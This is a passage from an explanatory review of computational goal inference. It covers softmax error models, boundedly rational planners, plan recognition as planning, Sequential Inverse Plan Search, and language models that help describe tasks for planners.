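Softmax choice allows for only one kind of mistake, a random slip. A cook who has just turned the wrong way is no more likely than before to do so again at the same spot, and slips that add many steps are much rarer than slips that add few. At β = 1, an action that adds ten steps to the shortest route is about 22,000 times less likely than the best action.

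Real mistakes are often systematic. People plan only a few steps ahead, forget what is in a drawer, follow an old routine, give in to temptation, or carry on with a plan that can no longer work. The softmax rule doesn't describe limited planning. As *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, an actor who followed the rule perfectly would need perfect estimates of the action values. Such an actor would know the value of every action but still sometimes choose a bad one.

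Systematic errors add up, unlike random slips, which tend to cancel out. In the corridor example with β = 1, suppose the actor wants goal B, on the right. After four steps right and one slip to the left, the probability of B is 99.8%. But if the actor habitually starts by walking three steps left, the probability of B falls to 0.2% after those steps. It returns to 50% only when the actor is back at the starting point, and by then a helper may have gone to the wrong end.

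### A key spent on the wrong door

Some mistakes can't be undone. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed people an animated character looking for one of three coloured gems in a maze. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one sequence, the character used a key on the first door on the way to the red gem without collecting the other two keys, then got stuck at a second door.

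People identified the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, even though they knew the character could no longer reach it. A softmax model instead lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow one, the only gem the character could still reach without a key.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each step has a reward of −1 and the game ends after 100 steps. A good planner could reach the red gem in 25 steps, so wasting the key lowers the action value from −25 to −100. With β = 1, this mistake is e⁷⁵ times less likely than the best action. For someone who wants the yellow gem, opening the door wastes only one step, so it is about 2.7 times less likely than the best action. The observer therefore favours the yellow gem by a factor of about 10³², although opening the door doesn't help anyone reach that gem. Under softmax choice, the more a mistake damages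 someone's chances of reaching a goal, the stronger the evidence against that goal.

Lowering β reduces the problem but makes every other action less informative. The best-fitting β for the softmax model in this maze was 0.125, the lowest value that Alanqary and colleagues tried. In the corridor, an actor with that β would step the wrong way 44% of the time.

Their own model treats the actor as a boundedly rational planner, who can make three kinds of mistake:

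- **Planning mistakes.** The actor searches ahead for a limited time, follows the resulting partial plan, then searches again. The search uses a rough estimate of distance that ignores locked doors, so a short search can lead straight to the wrong door.
- **Action mistakes.** The actor occasionally does something other than what they planned. All the alternatives are equally likely, whatever they cost.
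- **Goal mistakes.** In Block Words, the game of spelling with lettered blocks, the actor may temporarily mix up the letters of the word.

The model approximates the probability of each goal with Sequential Inverse Plan Search, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its estimates correlated at 0.87 with those of 18 people who watched 16 sequences in the maze, and at 0.86 with those of 27 people who watched Block Words. When the character spelled "paer", people and the model inferred "pear". The softmax model gave higher probabilities to words like "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer" than "pear" does.

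In Block Words, the softmax model matched people well on planning mistakes, probably because the character needed only one or two actions to undo them. In the maze, it matched people slightly better than the full model when the character took only a few wrong steps.

People could also infer the goal without working out what had gone wrong. Alanqary and colleagues asked participants about individual sequences. When a sequence contained a mistake, 81% noticed it in the maze and 70% in Block Words, but they correctly identified action mistakes only 20% of the time. The experimenters designed all the sequences, so these results show how observers interpret mistakes, not how often people make them.

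### Temptation and habit

Temptation can make people abandon a plan they still think is best. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. A larger k means a more impatient person.

Suppose someone discounts a reward t steps away by dividing its value by 1 + kt, where k is 1. They value a vegetarian café at 15 and a doughnut shop at 10. The doughnut shop is three steps away, and the café is one step further along the same route. At the start, the café is worth 15/5 = 3 and the doughnuts 10/4 = 2.5, so the person sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnuts are worth 10 and the café only 15/2 = 7.5. A "Naive" person doesn't foresee this change and eats doughnuts, while a "Sophisticated" person expects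 it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The model infers preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error together. Evans and colleagues tested it on a character who went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long way round to the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as random error. Of 50 people who judged the same choices, 54% thought the character preferred the café. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so this result is compatible with an even split, but it suggests that people don't simply assume that someone prefers what they choose most often.

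When observers didn't know whether the character's beliefs were accurate, they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation to explain such detours. For example, the character might not have known that a closer doughnut shop was open. Forgetting could produce similar behaviour, and *More Than Irrational* (2025) offers a general model of actors with limited memory.

Habits are different because they involve little or no planning. People repeat what worked before, which saves effort but can fail when the situation changes. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, tested whether observers take habits into account. They showed 264 people a map on which a commuter took the same route home two or eight times before a shortcut opened. Of those who had seen two trips, 94% expected the commuter to take the shortcut, as did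 86% of those who had seen eight.

Real people seem less flexible. Gershman and colleagues cite a study of virtual mazes in which most participants, after repeating a route nine times, overlooked half of the shortcuts that became available. The comparison is rough, because looking at a map is different from walking through a maze, but it fits the evidence Baker cites that people expect others to behave more rationally than they actually do.

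Participants allowed for habit more readily when the action was brief and routine. In another experiment, a new employee had been warned that the office doorknob would jam if turned anticlockwise. Participants predicted which way the employee would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 if the doorknobs at the employee's home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned anticlockwise. In a version where the home doorknobs turned anticlockwise, the average was 33 when the employee was in a hurry and 64 when they hesitated first. Participants apparently took hesitation as a sign that the employee was thinking instead of acting from habit.

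### Do better error models predict real people?

All of these experiments used invented characters. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) tested how well softmax choice predicts real people, using recordings of pairs playing Overcooked, a video game in which players cook and deliver soup together. The models were given the reward and had to predict each player's next action. Softmax choice did no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens.

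Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative applies the softmax rule to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

Here π is a policy and J(π) is its expected total reward. Each player follows one policy, and policies with higher expected reward are more likely. Because the player keeps the same policy, each action is evidence about what the player will do later, even if the observer already knows the goal.

Suppose a player can take either of two equally short routes around a counter. Ordinary softmax choice predicts a 50% chance of going right, however often the player has gone right before. With Laidlaw and Dragan's setting for the initial distribution over policies, the prediction rises to 86% after the player goes right once and 92% after the second time. Considering every possible policy would be impractical, so they trained neural networks to approximate the calculation. The resulting model adapted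 to a player within a game of less than three minutes. It predicted actions nearly as well as imitation learning, which trains a network to copy recorded human actions. Imitation learning needed far more data from the same kitchens.

Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if softmax choice can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward from behaviour either. This seems too strong when there are only a few possible goals, because a model can predict individual actions badly and still give the true goal a higher likelihood than the others.

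Another approach is to infer how much planning someone does. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives an example in which an actor prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes to the blue one when the orange one is hard to find. A limited search can explain this switch, but softmax choice can't, because softmax depends only on the true values and the best route to the orange star is no longer than before.

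Jacob and colleagues infer the actor's goals together with an inference budget, the amount of search the actor does when planning. They use search methods that can stop at any time and still give an answer, so a single run up to the largest budget also shows what someone with each smaller budget would do. Considering many budgets therefore adds little computation.

With simulated actors in a maze, this model predicted 44% of next moves correctly, compared with 20% for softmax choice. The gains on human data were much smaller. In chess, using one fixed budget for everyone gave 43.6% accuracy, and inferring budgets for players of different strengths raised it to 44.2%. But the inferred budgets increased with players' ratings and with the time available for each move, so they seem to capture something about how much people plan.

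Jacob and colleagues also used a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener picks it out. The model had to infer what a real person meant, which is closer to goal inference than predicting a chess move. With players grouped by skill, the model identified the right colour 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a softmax version. Taking the words literally already gave 83.3%, which left little room for improvement.

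The benefit was clearer when people had to act quickly. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their model learns one reward function and several policies, each looking a different number of steps ahead. It then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation.

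| Model | Crossing the road | Overtaking on the highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, unlimited horizon | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited horizon | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Horizon depends on the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation learning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

*Share of people's next actions predicted correctly in episodes that the models had not seen during training.*

Limiting the horizon improved the predictions, and letting it vary improved them further. But imitation learning, which doesn't represent rewards or planning, predicted actions best. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether their model could infer which of several goals someone had, something imitation learning can't do on its own.

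### When does the wrong error model matter?

If mistakes are brief and easy to undo, as they were in Block Words, later actions soon correct the observer's estimate. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises a more general theoretical result by Skalse and Abate. An observer who assumes softmax choice and has enough data will correctly infer which policies are best for the actor only if the actor takes optimal actions most often. Occasional slips satisfy this condition, even if they don't follow the softmax rule exactly. A strong habit can violate it, and watching for longer doesn't help if the wrong action is the usual one.

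A wrong model of human error does the most harm when a mistake is irreversible, happens repeatedly, or leads towards something else the person might want. Someone who strays into a doughnut shop may mislead an observer for longer than someone who strays towards a blank wall, because the shop is a plausible goal. A robot can limit the damage by lowering its confidence when a person's actions stop fitting the model, but this doesn't reveal what the person wants.

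Adding flexibility to the reward function may not help either. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice and planned as if the road were clear. They then fitted a standard model that assumed full attention but allowed for random errors, discounting and an unknown reward for driving on ice. The fitted model drove more erratically than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

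Banerjee and colleagues' own model, which infers what the driver pays attention to, could often recover such biases. In a more realistic driving simulator, it needed at least 12 minutes of driving data. A helper would therefore probably have to learn a person's biases over several tasks before it could use them to infer a goal early in the next one. Banerjee and colleagues tested the model only on simulated drivers, and they say that validating it on human behaviour is an important next step.

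Predicting someone's next action may not require knowing why they keep making the same mistake. Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could correctly predict that this person will smoke each day and still be wrong about what they want.

### The same behaviour fits many goals

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that this problem is very general. They use "planner" to mean the method by which someone turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner. But for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces the same behaviour.

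The following two explanations predict exactly the same actions:

| What the cook wants | How the cook chooses |
|---|---|
| To make pancakes | Usually picks the best action |
| To avoid making pancakes | Usually picks the worst action |

In the softmax choice rule, the second explanation reverses the sign of both β and the action values. Since (−β) × (−Q) = βQ, every action has the same probability under both explanations. An observer who starts out thinking the two are equally likely will still think so however many breakfasts they watch. Watching the cook in other kitchens doesn't help either. This problem is worse than some of the ambiguity in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which an observer can resolve by watching an optimal actor in enough different environments.

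Preferring the simpler explanation does not reveal what the cook wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the two explanations in the table are about equally simple, because reversing two signs takes very little code. Other absurd explanations are even simpler than a realistic one, which would have to describe all the cook's biases in detail. For example, the cook might want nothing and just happen to act this way.

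Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are among the simplest, given a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex, and support this with informal arguments.

Their argument assumes that the observer already knows the person's policy and can predict every action, so it doesn't show that predicting behaviour is impossible. But a helper also needs to know which explanation is right, because it should fetch the frying pan under the first and hide the pan under the second.

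Bayesian theory-of-mind models avoid the most absurd explanations by assuming that β is positive and that people have ordinary goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these normative assumptions. They argue that people must share some such assumptions, because people often agree about one another's goals. A kitchen robot can safely assume that nobody is trying to cook as badly as possible. It is harder to tell whether someone likes doughnuts best or simply can't resist them, because both are common.

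There are several ways to narrow down the remaining explanations:

- **Use known biases.** The observer can consider only planners with limitations that psychologists have documented, as Evans and colleagues do with hyperbolic discounting. Several explanations may still fit, and the list may leave out the bias that matters.
- **Learn how the person plans.** A robot could watch someone cook dishes they have named in advance, then use what it learns when it doesn't know the dish. This assumes that the person plans in much the same way both times.
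- **Look for more informative decisions.** *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that some one-off choices between two options under uncertainty can reveal exact preferences, even if the person doesn't choose optimally. The result doesn't cover long sequences of actions such as preparing a meal.
- **Ask.** An answer is also a form of behaviour, so the robot has to assume that it is sincere. In a kitchen, this is usually a safer assumption than that the cook plans well.

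Allowing for several ways of planning multiplies the combinations the observer has to consider, as uncertain beliefs do. But simulating someone who looks only a few steps ahead can take much less computation than solving a complete MDP.

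## Can planning only when needed make goal inference fast enough?

Value iteration works out what to do in every state, but an observer watching one cook only needs plans that start from the cook's current state. A classical planner is a program that takes a starting state, a goal and a list of actions with their effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. It stops when it finds one, so it may never examine most of the states. But the plan covers only one route, so if the cook does something else, the planner has to search again.

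### Plan recognition as planning

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) uses classical planners to infer goals. The method keeps a goal only if an optimal plan for it includes the observed actions in the same order. In one example, someone is stacking lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray", and each word takes at least 14 moves. The observer sees them take T off A, take R off E and then pick up T. With these three moves included, "tray" can still be spelled in 14 moves, but the other two words would take more, so only "tray" remains.

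Ramírez and Geffner turn the observed actions into extra goals so that the planner finds the optimal plan that includes them. The planner then has to make the three moves in order as well as spell "tray". The observer doesn't need to see every action, so the method can still be used if the cook's back sometimes blocks the camera.

This method has no tolerance for mistakes. A single wasted step can rule out every goal on the list. In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the all-or-nothing test with a probability:

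P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ)), where Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

O stands for the observed actions. c(G, O) is the cost of the lowest-cost plan for goal G that includes them, and c(G, not O) is the cost of the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. If reaching the goal costs more with the observed actions than without them, Δ is positive and the likelihood falls below one half. The observer then combines the likelihood with the goal prior using Bayes' rule.

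Their example is a walk on an 11 by 11 grid with six possible destinations, A to F. A straight step costs 1 and a diagonal one √2. After six steps, the cheapest route to A that includes those steps costs 7 + 3√2, or about 11.2, and the cheapest route that doesn't costs 1 + 5√2, or about 8.1. The difference is 3.17 for A but only 0.83 for C. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C, so if the two started out equally probable, C is now about 7.6 times as probable as A. The walker was heading for E, which became clearly the most probable destination only after 11 steps.

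The formula considers only the best plan of each kind. Suppose there are four equally good ways to make pancakes, and only one begins with the eggs. Someone choosing among the four at random would start with the eggs a quarter of the time, but Δ is zero, so the formula gives a likelihood of one half. Ramírez and Geffner accept this error because it is small when the best plan is much better than the alternatives.

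Each goal requires two calls to the planner. In a kitchen test with three possible goals (breakfast, lunch and dinner), a planner that guaranteed optimal plans took between 78 and 488 seconds to rank the goals. A planner that accepted the first plan it found took at most 1.6 seconds. Given half of the actions, it always ranked the true meal first, sometimes tied with another. The actions came from generated plans, not real cooks. In a test with 20 possible words to spell, even the faster planner needed about 53 seconds.

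The 2009 paper had already tried a faster method that estimates a plan for each goal without search. It took less than 0.4 seconds for 20 words, and the goals it kept overlapped with those of the exact method by 74% to 94%, depending on how many actions were visible. That is fast enough to keep up with someone who acts every 0.6 seconds, but the method only filters goals and doesn't assign them probabilities. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) still described planners as too slow for most real-time uses, even those that produce imperfect plans, and suggested computing the costs in advance.

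### Planning less often

In real time, the observed actions change with every step, so the observer has to solve both planning problems again for each goal. With ten dishes and 30 observed actions, that makes 2 × 10 × 30 = 600 calls to the planner.

One way to reduce this is to replace c(G, not O) with c(G), the cost of the cheapest plan of any kind, which the observer needs to calculate only once per goal. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) shows that this gives the same answer in less than half the time, unless every cheapest plan for a goal includes the observed actions, in which case the answers can differ. Suppose someone who can't move diagonally takes a step up, and there are three possible destinations above them, one directly overhead. A cheapest route to any of the three can include that step, but only the routes to the destination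 directly overhead must include it. The original formula therefore gives that destination a higher probability, while the simpler one gives all three the same probability.

Masters and Sardina prove that an observer watching someone walk to a destination can rank the possible destinations using only the starting point and the present location. The ranking depends on how much closer the person has come to each destination. The distance walked so far doesn't affect the order, because it is the same whichever destination the person has in mind.

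This is enough to handle the maze trials in which the alien walked around a wall instead of through the gap. Suppose, for illustration, that the alien has taken six steps and is now five steps from A and six from B. At the start, A was 11 steps away and B was 10 steps away through the gap. The alien is now six steps closer to A but only four steps closer to B, so A is more likely. Without the gap, B would have been 12 steps away at the start, and the two goals would be equally likely. The heuristic based only on the latest move did not account for this difference.

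However, the method can't give recent steps more weight. Someone who walked most of the way to one airport gate and then turned back gets the same ranking of likely goals as someone who came straight to the same spot. This is sensible if the first person was only buying a newspaper, but not if they changed their mind about where to go.

If the entrances and destinations are known, the observer can compute the rankings for every location in advance. Masters and Sardina also calculate a radius around each destination within which that destination is certain to be the most probable. In the corridor example, where the actor starts halfway between the goals, the radius around goal B is five steps. If the actor starts two steps from B, the radius shrinks to two, because being near B is weak evidence of heading there when the actor started nearby.

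Vered and Kaminka (2017), in *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains*, reduce the number of planner calls for movement through continuous space. They first plan the ideal route to each goal. After each observation, they join the path so far to a new route from the present location, and score the goal by dividing the cost of the ideal route by the cost of the combined one. A goal scores 1 if the person has wasted no effort on the way to it. This takes at most 10 × (30 + 1) = 310 calls in the example with ten dishes. Two shortcuts can reduce that further:

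- **Keep the old plans.** If the new observation lies closer to the planned route for the leading goal than to any other route, the observer doesn't call the planner. If this happens every time, ten calls are enough for the whole task.
- **Drop unlikely goals.** If the person turns too sharply away from the planned route to a goal, the observer removes that goal for good. Vered and Kaminka used a threshold of 120 degrees in their navigation tests.

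Dropping candidate goals is risky in a kitchen, where a cook may walk away from the stove to fetch a pan to use on it. Vered and Kaminka acknowledge that one wrong removal can prevent the observer from ever finding the right goal.

Their scores are also better for ranking goals than for deciding how sure to be. After two steps right in the corridor example, B scores 5/5 and A scores 5/9. Scaling these scores to add up to one gives B a probability of 0.64, compared with 0.98 under softmax choice with β = 1. A robot that waits for 90% confidence would act on the softmax probability but not on the scaled score, although both methods rank B first.

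Other researchers avoid the planner altogether. Masters and Sardina describe work by Pereira and colleagues that uses landmarks, facts that must become true on the way to a goal. A filled muffin tin, for example, would be a landmark for making muffins. The observer extracts the landmarks for each goal beforehand, then checks which ones the person has achieved.

These planning methods generally assume that every goal can still be reached. If the person has made a goal unreachable, no plan leads to it, so the observer has no plan cost to compare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues demonstrated the problem in the maze with gems, doors and single-use keys. In one sequence, the character used its only key on the first of two doors in front of the blue gem. A version of plan recognition as planning then gave all three gems equal probability, although it had already ruled out the red one. In another sequence,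 the method chose the yellow gem because it was the only one still reachable.

In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, Masters and Sardina found that leading systems gave counter-intuitive results even when someone was only slightly inefficient.

### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues address both problems by assuming that the actor also plans only when needed. Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), is the one that Alanqary and colleagues later used to study mistakes. It assumes that the actor behaves as follows:

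1. The actor searches for a route to the goal, but looks at only a limited number of states. This budget varies at random and averages 38 states in the main tests.
2. The search favours states with a low total of cost so far and estimated cost to the goal. Some randomness means that it doesn't always pick the most promising one.
3. When the budget runs out, the actor follows the partial plan towards the last state the search selected.
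4. When that plan ends, or something unexpected happens, the actor searches again with a new budget.

Because the estimate in step 2 can be crude, an actor with a small budget may waste a key on the wrong door. Such dead ends are ordinary under the model, so observing one doesn't greatly lower the inferred probability of the goal.

The observer can't know the actor's plan, so it keeps a set of weighted guesses, usually called particles. Each particle combines a goal with a plan for reaching it. The main tests used ten particles per goal. After every action, the observer does the following:

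1. **Extend the plans that have run out.** If a particle's plan already includes the next action, the observer uses it. Only a particle whose plan has ended or failed needs a new search.
2. **Compare each prediction with what happened.** Particles that predicted the new state gain weight relative to those that didn't.
3. **Add up the weights for each goal.** The totals, scaled to add up to one, are the goal probabilities.
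4. **Resample if necessary.** When a few particles have most of the weight, the observer copies the likely ones and discards the unlikely ones.
5. **Renew some of the particles.** The observer may give a particle a new goal that seems close to the present state, or a new plan from around the point where the old one went wrong. A statistical test decides whether to accept the change, so that these suggestions don't distort the probabilities.

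Suppose one particle represents the hypothesis that a cook wants pancakes and plans to fetch the flour and then the eggs. If the cook does that, the observer doesn't need to plan for this particle again until the third action. A second particle, in which the cook wants muffins and plans to fetch the tin first, loses weight as soon as the cook takes the flour.

A particle loses weight quickly when its predictions are wrong. In the main tests, each yes-or-no fact that a particle gets wrong makes it 19 times less likely than one that gets it right. A particle whose predicted position is one square off becomes about 3,000 times less likely. This helps the observer react at once when someone changes direction, but it can also eliminate a particle that has the right goal but a slightly different route. Steps 4 and 5 are meant to limit this damage. Renewal was needed for paths with serious mistakes,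 but it is hard to tune and can slow the algorithm down, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left it out when they measured speed and accuracy.

### How fast and accurate was it?

The 2020 tests compared SIPS with a baseline that used value iteration and softmax choice on four tasks. In the first, a taxi driver takes a passenger across a small grid. The second is the maze with gems, and the third is spelling words with blocks. In the fourth, a hacker carries out one of 20 combinations of attacks on up to ten servers. Three of the tasks had too many states for ordinary value iteration, so for those the baseline updated only a random sample of states.

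| Task | Goals | States | Start-up, SIPS | Start-up, value iteration | Correct goal ranked first, SIPS | Correct goal ranked first, value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 13 s | 2.2 s | 67% | 92% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | about 10⁵ | 3.3 s | 3,326 s | 74% | 33% |
| Block Words | 5 | about 10⁵ | 21 s | 687 s | 91% | 56% |
| Computer attacks | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 375 s | 18,038 s | 87% | 5% |

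*Accuracy three quarters of the way through each path.*

With 20 goals, value iteration took five hours of preparation and still did no better than chance. In the taxi task, it was faster and more accurate than planning on demand late in the path, because 125 states are few enough to solve completely. Planning on demand is therefore not always better. A robot that only has to predict movement around a small room could just as well use a precomputed table.

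The start-up times exaggerate the difference between the algorithms because SIPS ran in Julia and value iteration in Python, on different computers. The number of states each method visited is a fairer comparison. In the maze, SIPS visited about 2,100 states and value iteration made 250,000 updates, about 120 times as many. The start-up times differed by a factor of 1,000. Value iteration hadn't converged after those updates, but in preliminary tests, running it up to four times as long barely improved the results.

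In a second baseline, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave value iteration the test paths in advance, so that it updated only the states the actors visited. For the computer attacks, this baseline ranked the right goal first every time at the three-quarter point, after 98 seconds of preparation. The softmax model could therefore infer these goals, but value iteration had lacked information about which states mattered. A real observer doesn't know these states in advance, but can guess them by searching from the present state.

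Plan recognition as planning was generally the most accurate method. In the computer-attack tests, it ranked the correct goal first every time, but each update took over five minutes on average, compared with about 4 to 12 seconds for SIPS. This version recomputed the optimal plan for every goal at every step, without Vered and Kaminka's shortcuts, so a more efficient version might have narrowed the gap in speed. SIPS also has its clearest advantage when agents make irreversible mistakes, which most of the tasks did not include.

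SIPS was still too slow for many real-time uses. Its average time per step, including start-up time spread over the path, ranged from 0.9 seconds in the maze to 28 seconds for the computer attacks. After start-up, each step took between 0.7 and 6.6 seconds. The Minecraft players acted every 0.6 seconds, so SIPS came close to their pace only in the maze, which had just three goals.

### Does it match people?

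In a pilot study, eight people (five, according to the paper's supplement) judged the goal in ten maze sequences, six of which included detours or failures. The probabilities from SIPS correlated with people's average judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for value iteration with the paths given in advance.

The two methods differed most when the character turned back. In one sequence, it picked up a key, opened a door and then went back for a second key that it needed only for the blue gem. At that point, people and SIPS switched to the blue gem as the likely goal. The softmax model still rated the yellow gem as more likely, because it treats a step back as a random slip that undoes the previous step. Plan recognition as planning was also slow to switch, because it compares the whole path with the ideal one, and by then the path was a very inefficient way to reach the blue gem.

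Most of the accuracy figures come from simulated actors, and many of those actors planned exactly as SIPS assumes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also collected paths from five people, who each completed 30 tasks. Three quarters of the way through each path, SIPS ranked the person's goal first 79% of the time in the maze (33% by guessing) and 73% of the time in Block Words (20% by guessing). Five people are too few for a firm estimate, but the experiment tests predictions of real people's goals, which most experiments on Bayesian theory-of-mind models don't attempt.

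SIPS still worked reasonably well when the simulated actors had a different budget or searched more randomly than it assumed. A wrong assumption about how they estimated distance could lower accuracy more. In Block Words, accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when the actors judged progress only by counting how many parts of the goal were still missing. Some of that drop came from the actors' erratic behaviour, since accuracy was even lower, at 37%, when SIPS used the same distance estimate as the actors.

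### What has followed since 2020?

The 2020 figures come from an ordinary 1.9 GHz processor and an early version of the software, so they don't show what is possible now. By 2024, Tan Zhi-Xuan had reported faster-than-real-time results with hundreds of goals, though we would need similar measurements from a busy kitchen to know how well the method works there. Planners also continue to improve. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) improved results on standard planning problems by using methods from goal recognition to guide a planner's search.

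Two recent studies of social learning replace a full search for the actor's plan with simpler calculations. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), 222 people played a treasure hunt on a small map. To get past a barrier, players needed an amulet, but they didn't know which wizard had it. At each step, they could move or, for a smaller penalty, watch another character who knew. Watching helped only if that character's goal required the same amulet, so players had to infer the goal while the character was still walking.

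Instead of solving an MDP, the model in this study estimates the value of each action by finding the optimal plan that begins with it, then uses a softmax to turn these values into choice probabilities. The corridor example used the same approximation, which ignores the actor's future mistakes. With three goals and four directions of movement, this takes at most 12 short searches per step for each possible location of the amulet.

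The results suggest that people are good at judging when they have seen enough. On one map, they watched for 2.9 steps on average, until the character made a turn that revealed which wizard had the amulet. When the experimenters added two more wizards, the turn no longer revealed this, and people watched for 7.0 steps. The model used about as many observations as people did in both cases. Across all the maps, its number of observations correlated with people's at 0.83.

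Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, extended the game to several characters, some of whom didn't know where the amulet was. The correlations rose to between 0.90 and 0.95. This model uses the particle method from SIPS, but with one particle for every combination of goal and belief, so it doesn't have to sample. It also calculates all the probabilities before the game begins, so it only has to look them up during the game. For each map, it stores one table with the probability of each goal after each step, and another with the probability of each belief given the goal.

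This is a reasonable choice for a psychology experiment. The maps have 12 × 11 squares, the characters follow paths that the experimenters know in advance, and the study is about people's decisions to watch, not computing speed. The strong correlations support the account of how people decide when to watch. But neither study reports running times, so the results don't show that the model could keep up with someone whose path nobody had prepared for. No table of this kind would cover the trillions of different paths a cook could take through a kitchen.

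### Which limits remain?

Planning on demand largely solves the problem of having too many states. In the computer-attack task, SIPS visited about 13,000 of roughly 10³⁰ states. Planning on demand also makes it easier to handle a changing scene. If someone leaves a chair in the aisle, the observer needs new plans only for the particles whose routes are blocked. Some problems are still hard to search even from a single state, especially if the estimate of the remaining distance is misleading. Limiting the search budget limits planning time, but the resulting plans may then be worse than those of a person who knows the kitchen well.

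The number of goals is still a problem. The kitchen with twelve objects had 4,095 possible goals, so ten particles for each would make 40,950. If each particle needs a first plan with an average budget of 38 states, the observer has to examine about 1.6 million states before the cook has done anything. That is far fewer than the 2 × 10¹⁵ values in the complete table, but the first round of plans would still take more than 14 hours at the speed of the 2020 software, which visited fewer than 30 states per second in the computer-attack task. Even software a thousand times faster would need about 50 seconds. An observer with this many possible goals has to consider only a few at a time, as people seem to do when nobody gives them a list.

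The amount of computation multiplies again if the actor's beliefs are also unknown. The original SIPS model and classical planners both assume that the actor knows the state of the world. The 2026 treasure hunt could include every combination of goal and belief because there were only three chests and a handful of wizards. In the kitchen, a cook could believe that the objects are in any one of billions of arrangements.

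The planner also needs a description of the task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write theirs in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard format that lists the conditions and effects of each action. Pouring batter into a tin, for example, requires batter and an empty tin, and leaves the tin full. Such a description is far more compact than a table of states, and the same one works for every goal. But the planner can't account for anything the modeller left out, however fast it searches.

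Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their work is limited by its finite list of goals and its lack of subgoals. They also note that everyday actions often have uncertain effects and that there may be infinitely many actions to choose from. For example, a cook can pour any amount of milk, but a classical planner requires a list of separate options. Someone has to decide which amounts to include and whether the differences between them help distinguish one dish from another.

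## Can language models and trained networks take over the planning?

A planner can search only a task that someone has described to it, and it must search again for every goal. Learned systems may help with both problems. Language models have learned from text what people tend to do in settings such as kitchens, and a neural network can learn to infer goals from actions without any search. The amount of computation left to do while the person acts depends on which part of goal inference the learned system takes over.

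| What the learned system supplies | What remains to be computed as the person acts |
|---|---|
| The task model, such as the objects, the rules and the relevant mental states | A plan for every candidate goal |
| The action likelihoods | A call to the learned system for every goal, then Bayes' rule |
| The goal probabilities | One run of the learned system |

### Writing the task model

In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 to turn written descriptions of a game show into code. In the show, a contestant heads for one of three trophies, some of them behind locked doors. The language model translated the rules into the Planning Domain Definition Language, and a program generated a map that fitted the description. A standard search algorithm then found the shortest route to each trophy, and NIPE inferred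 which one the contestant wanted using softmax choice and Bayes' rule, much as in the maze models.

In one description, a contestant named Alice has a gold trophy two steps to her east, a silver one three steps to her south and a bronze one five steps to her south. She walks four steps south. People judged that she wanted the bronze trophy, since someone who wanted the silver one would have stopped a step earlier, and NIPE gave the same answer. When Ying and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and the larger GPT-4 directly, both favoured silver. Over all 18 descriptions, NIPE's probabilities correlated with people's ratings at 0.93, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5.

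Those language models date from early 2023, and current ones would probably do much better without help. The more lasting result is that a weak language model was enough when it only had to describe the task. In one version of the game, a key opened only doors of a different colour, and GPT-4's direct answers were almost uncorrelated with people's. GPT-3.5 only had to translate this rule, and the search computed its consequences.

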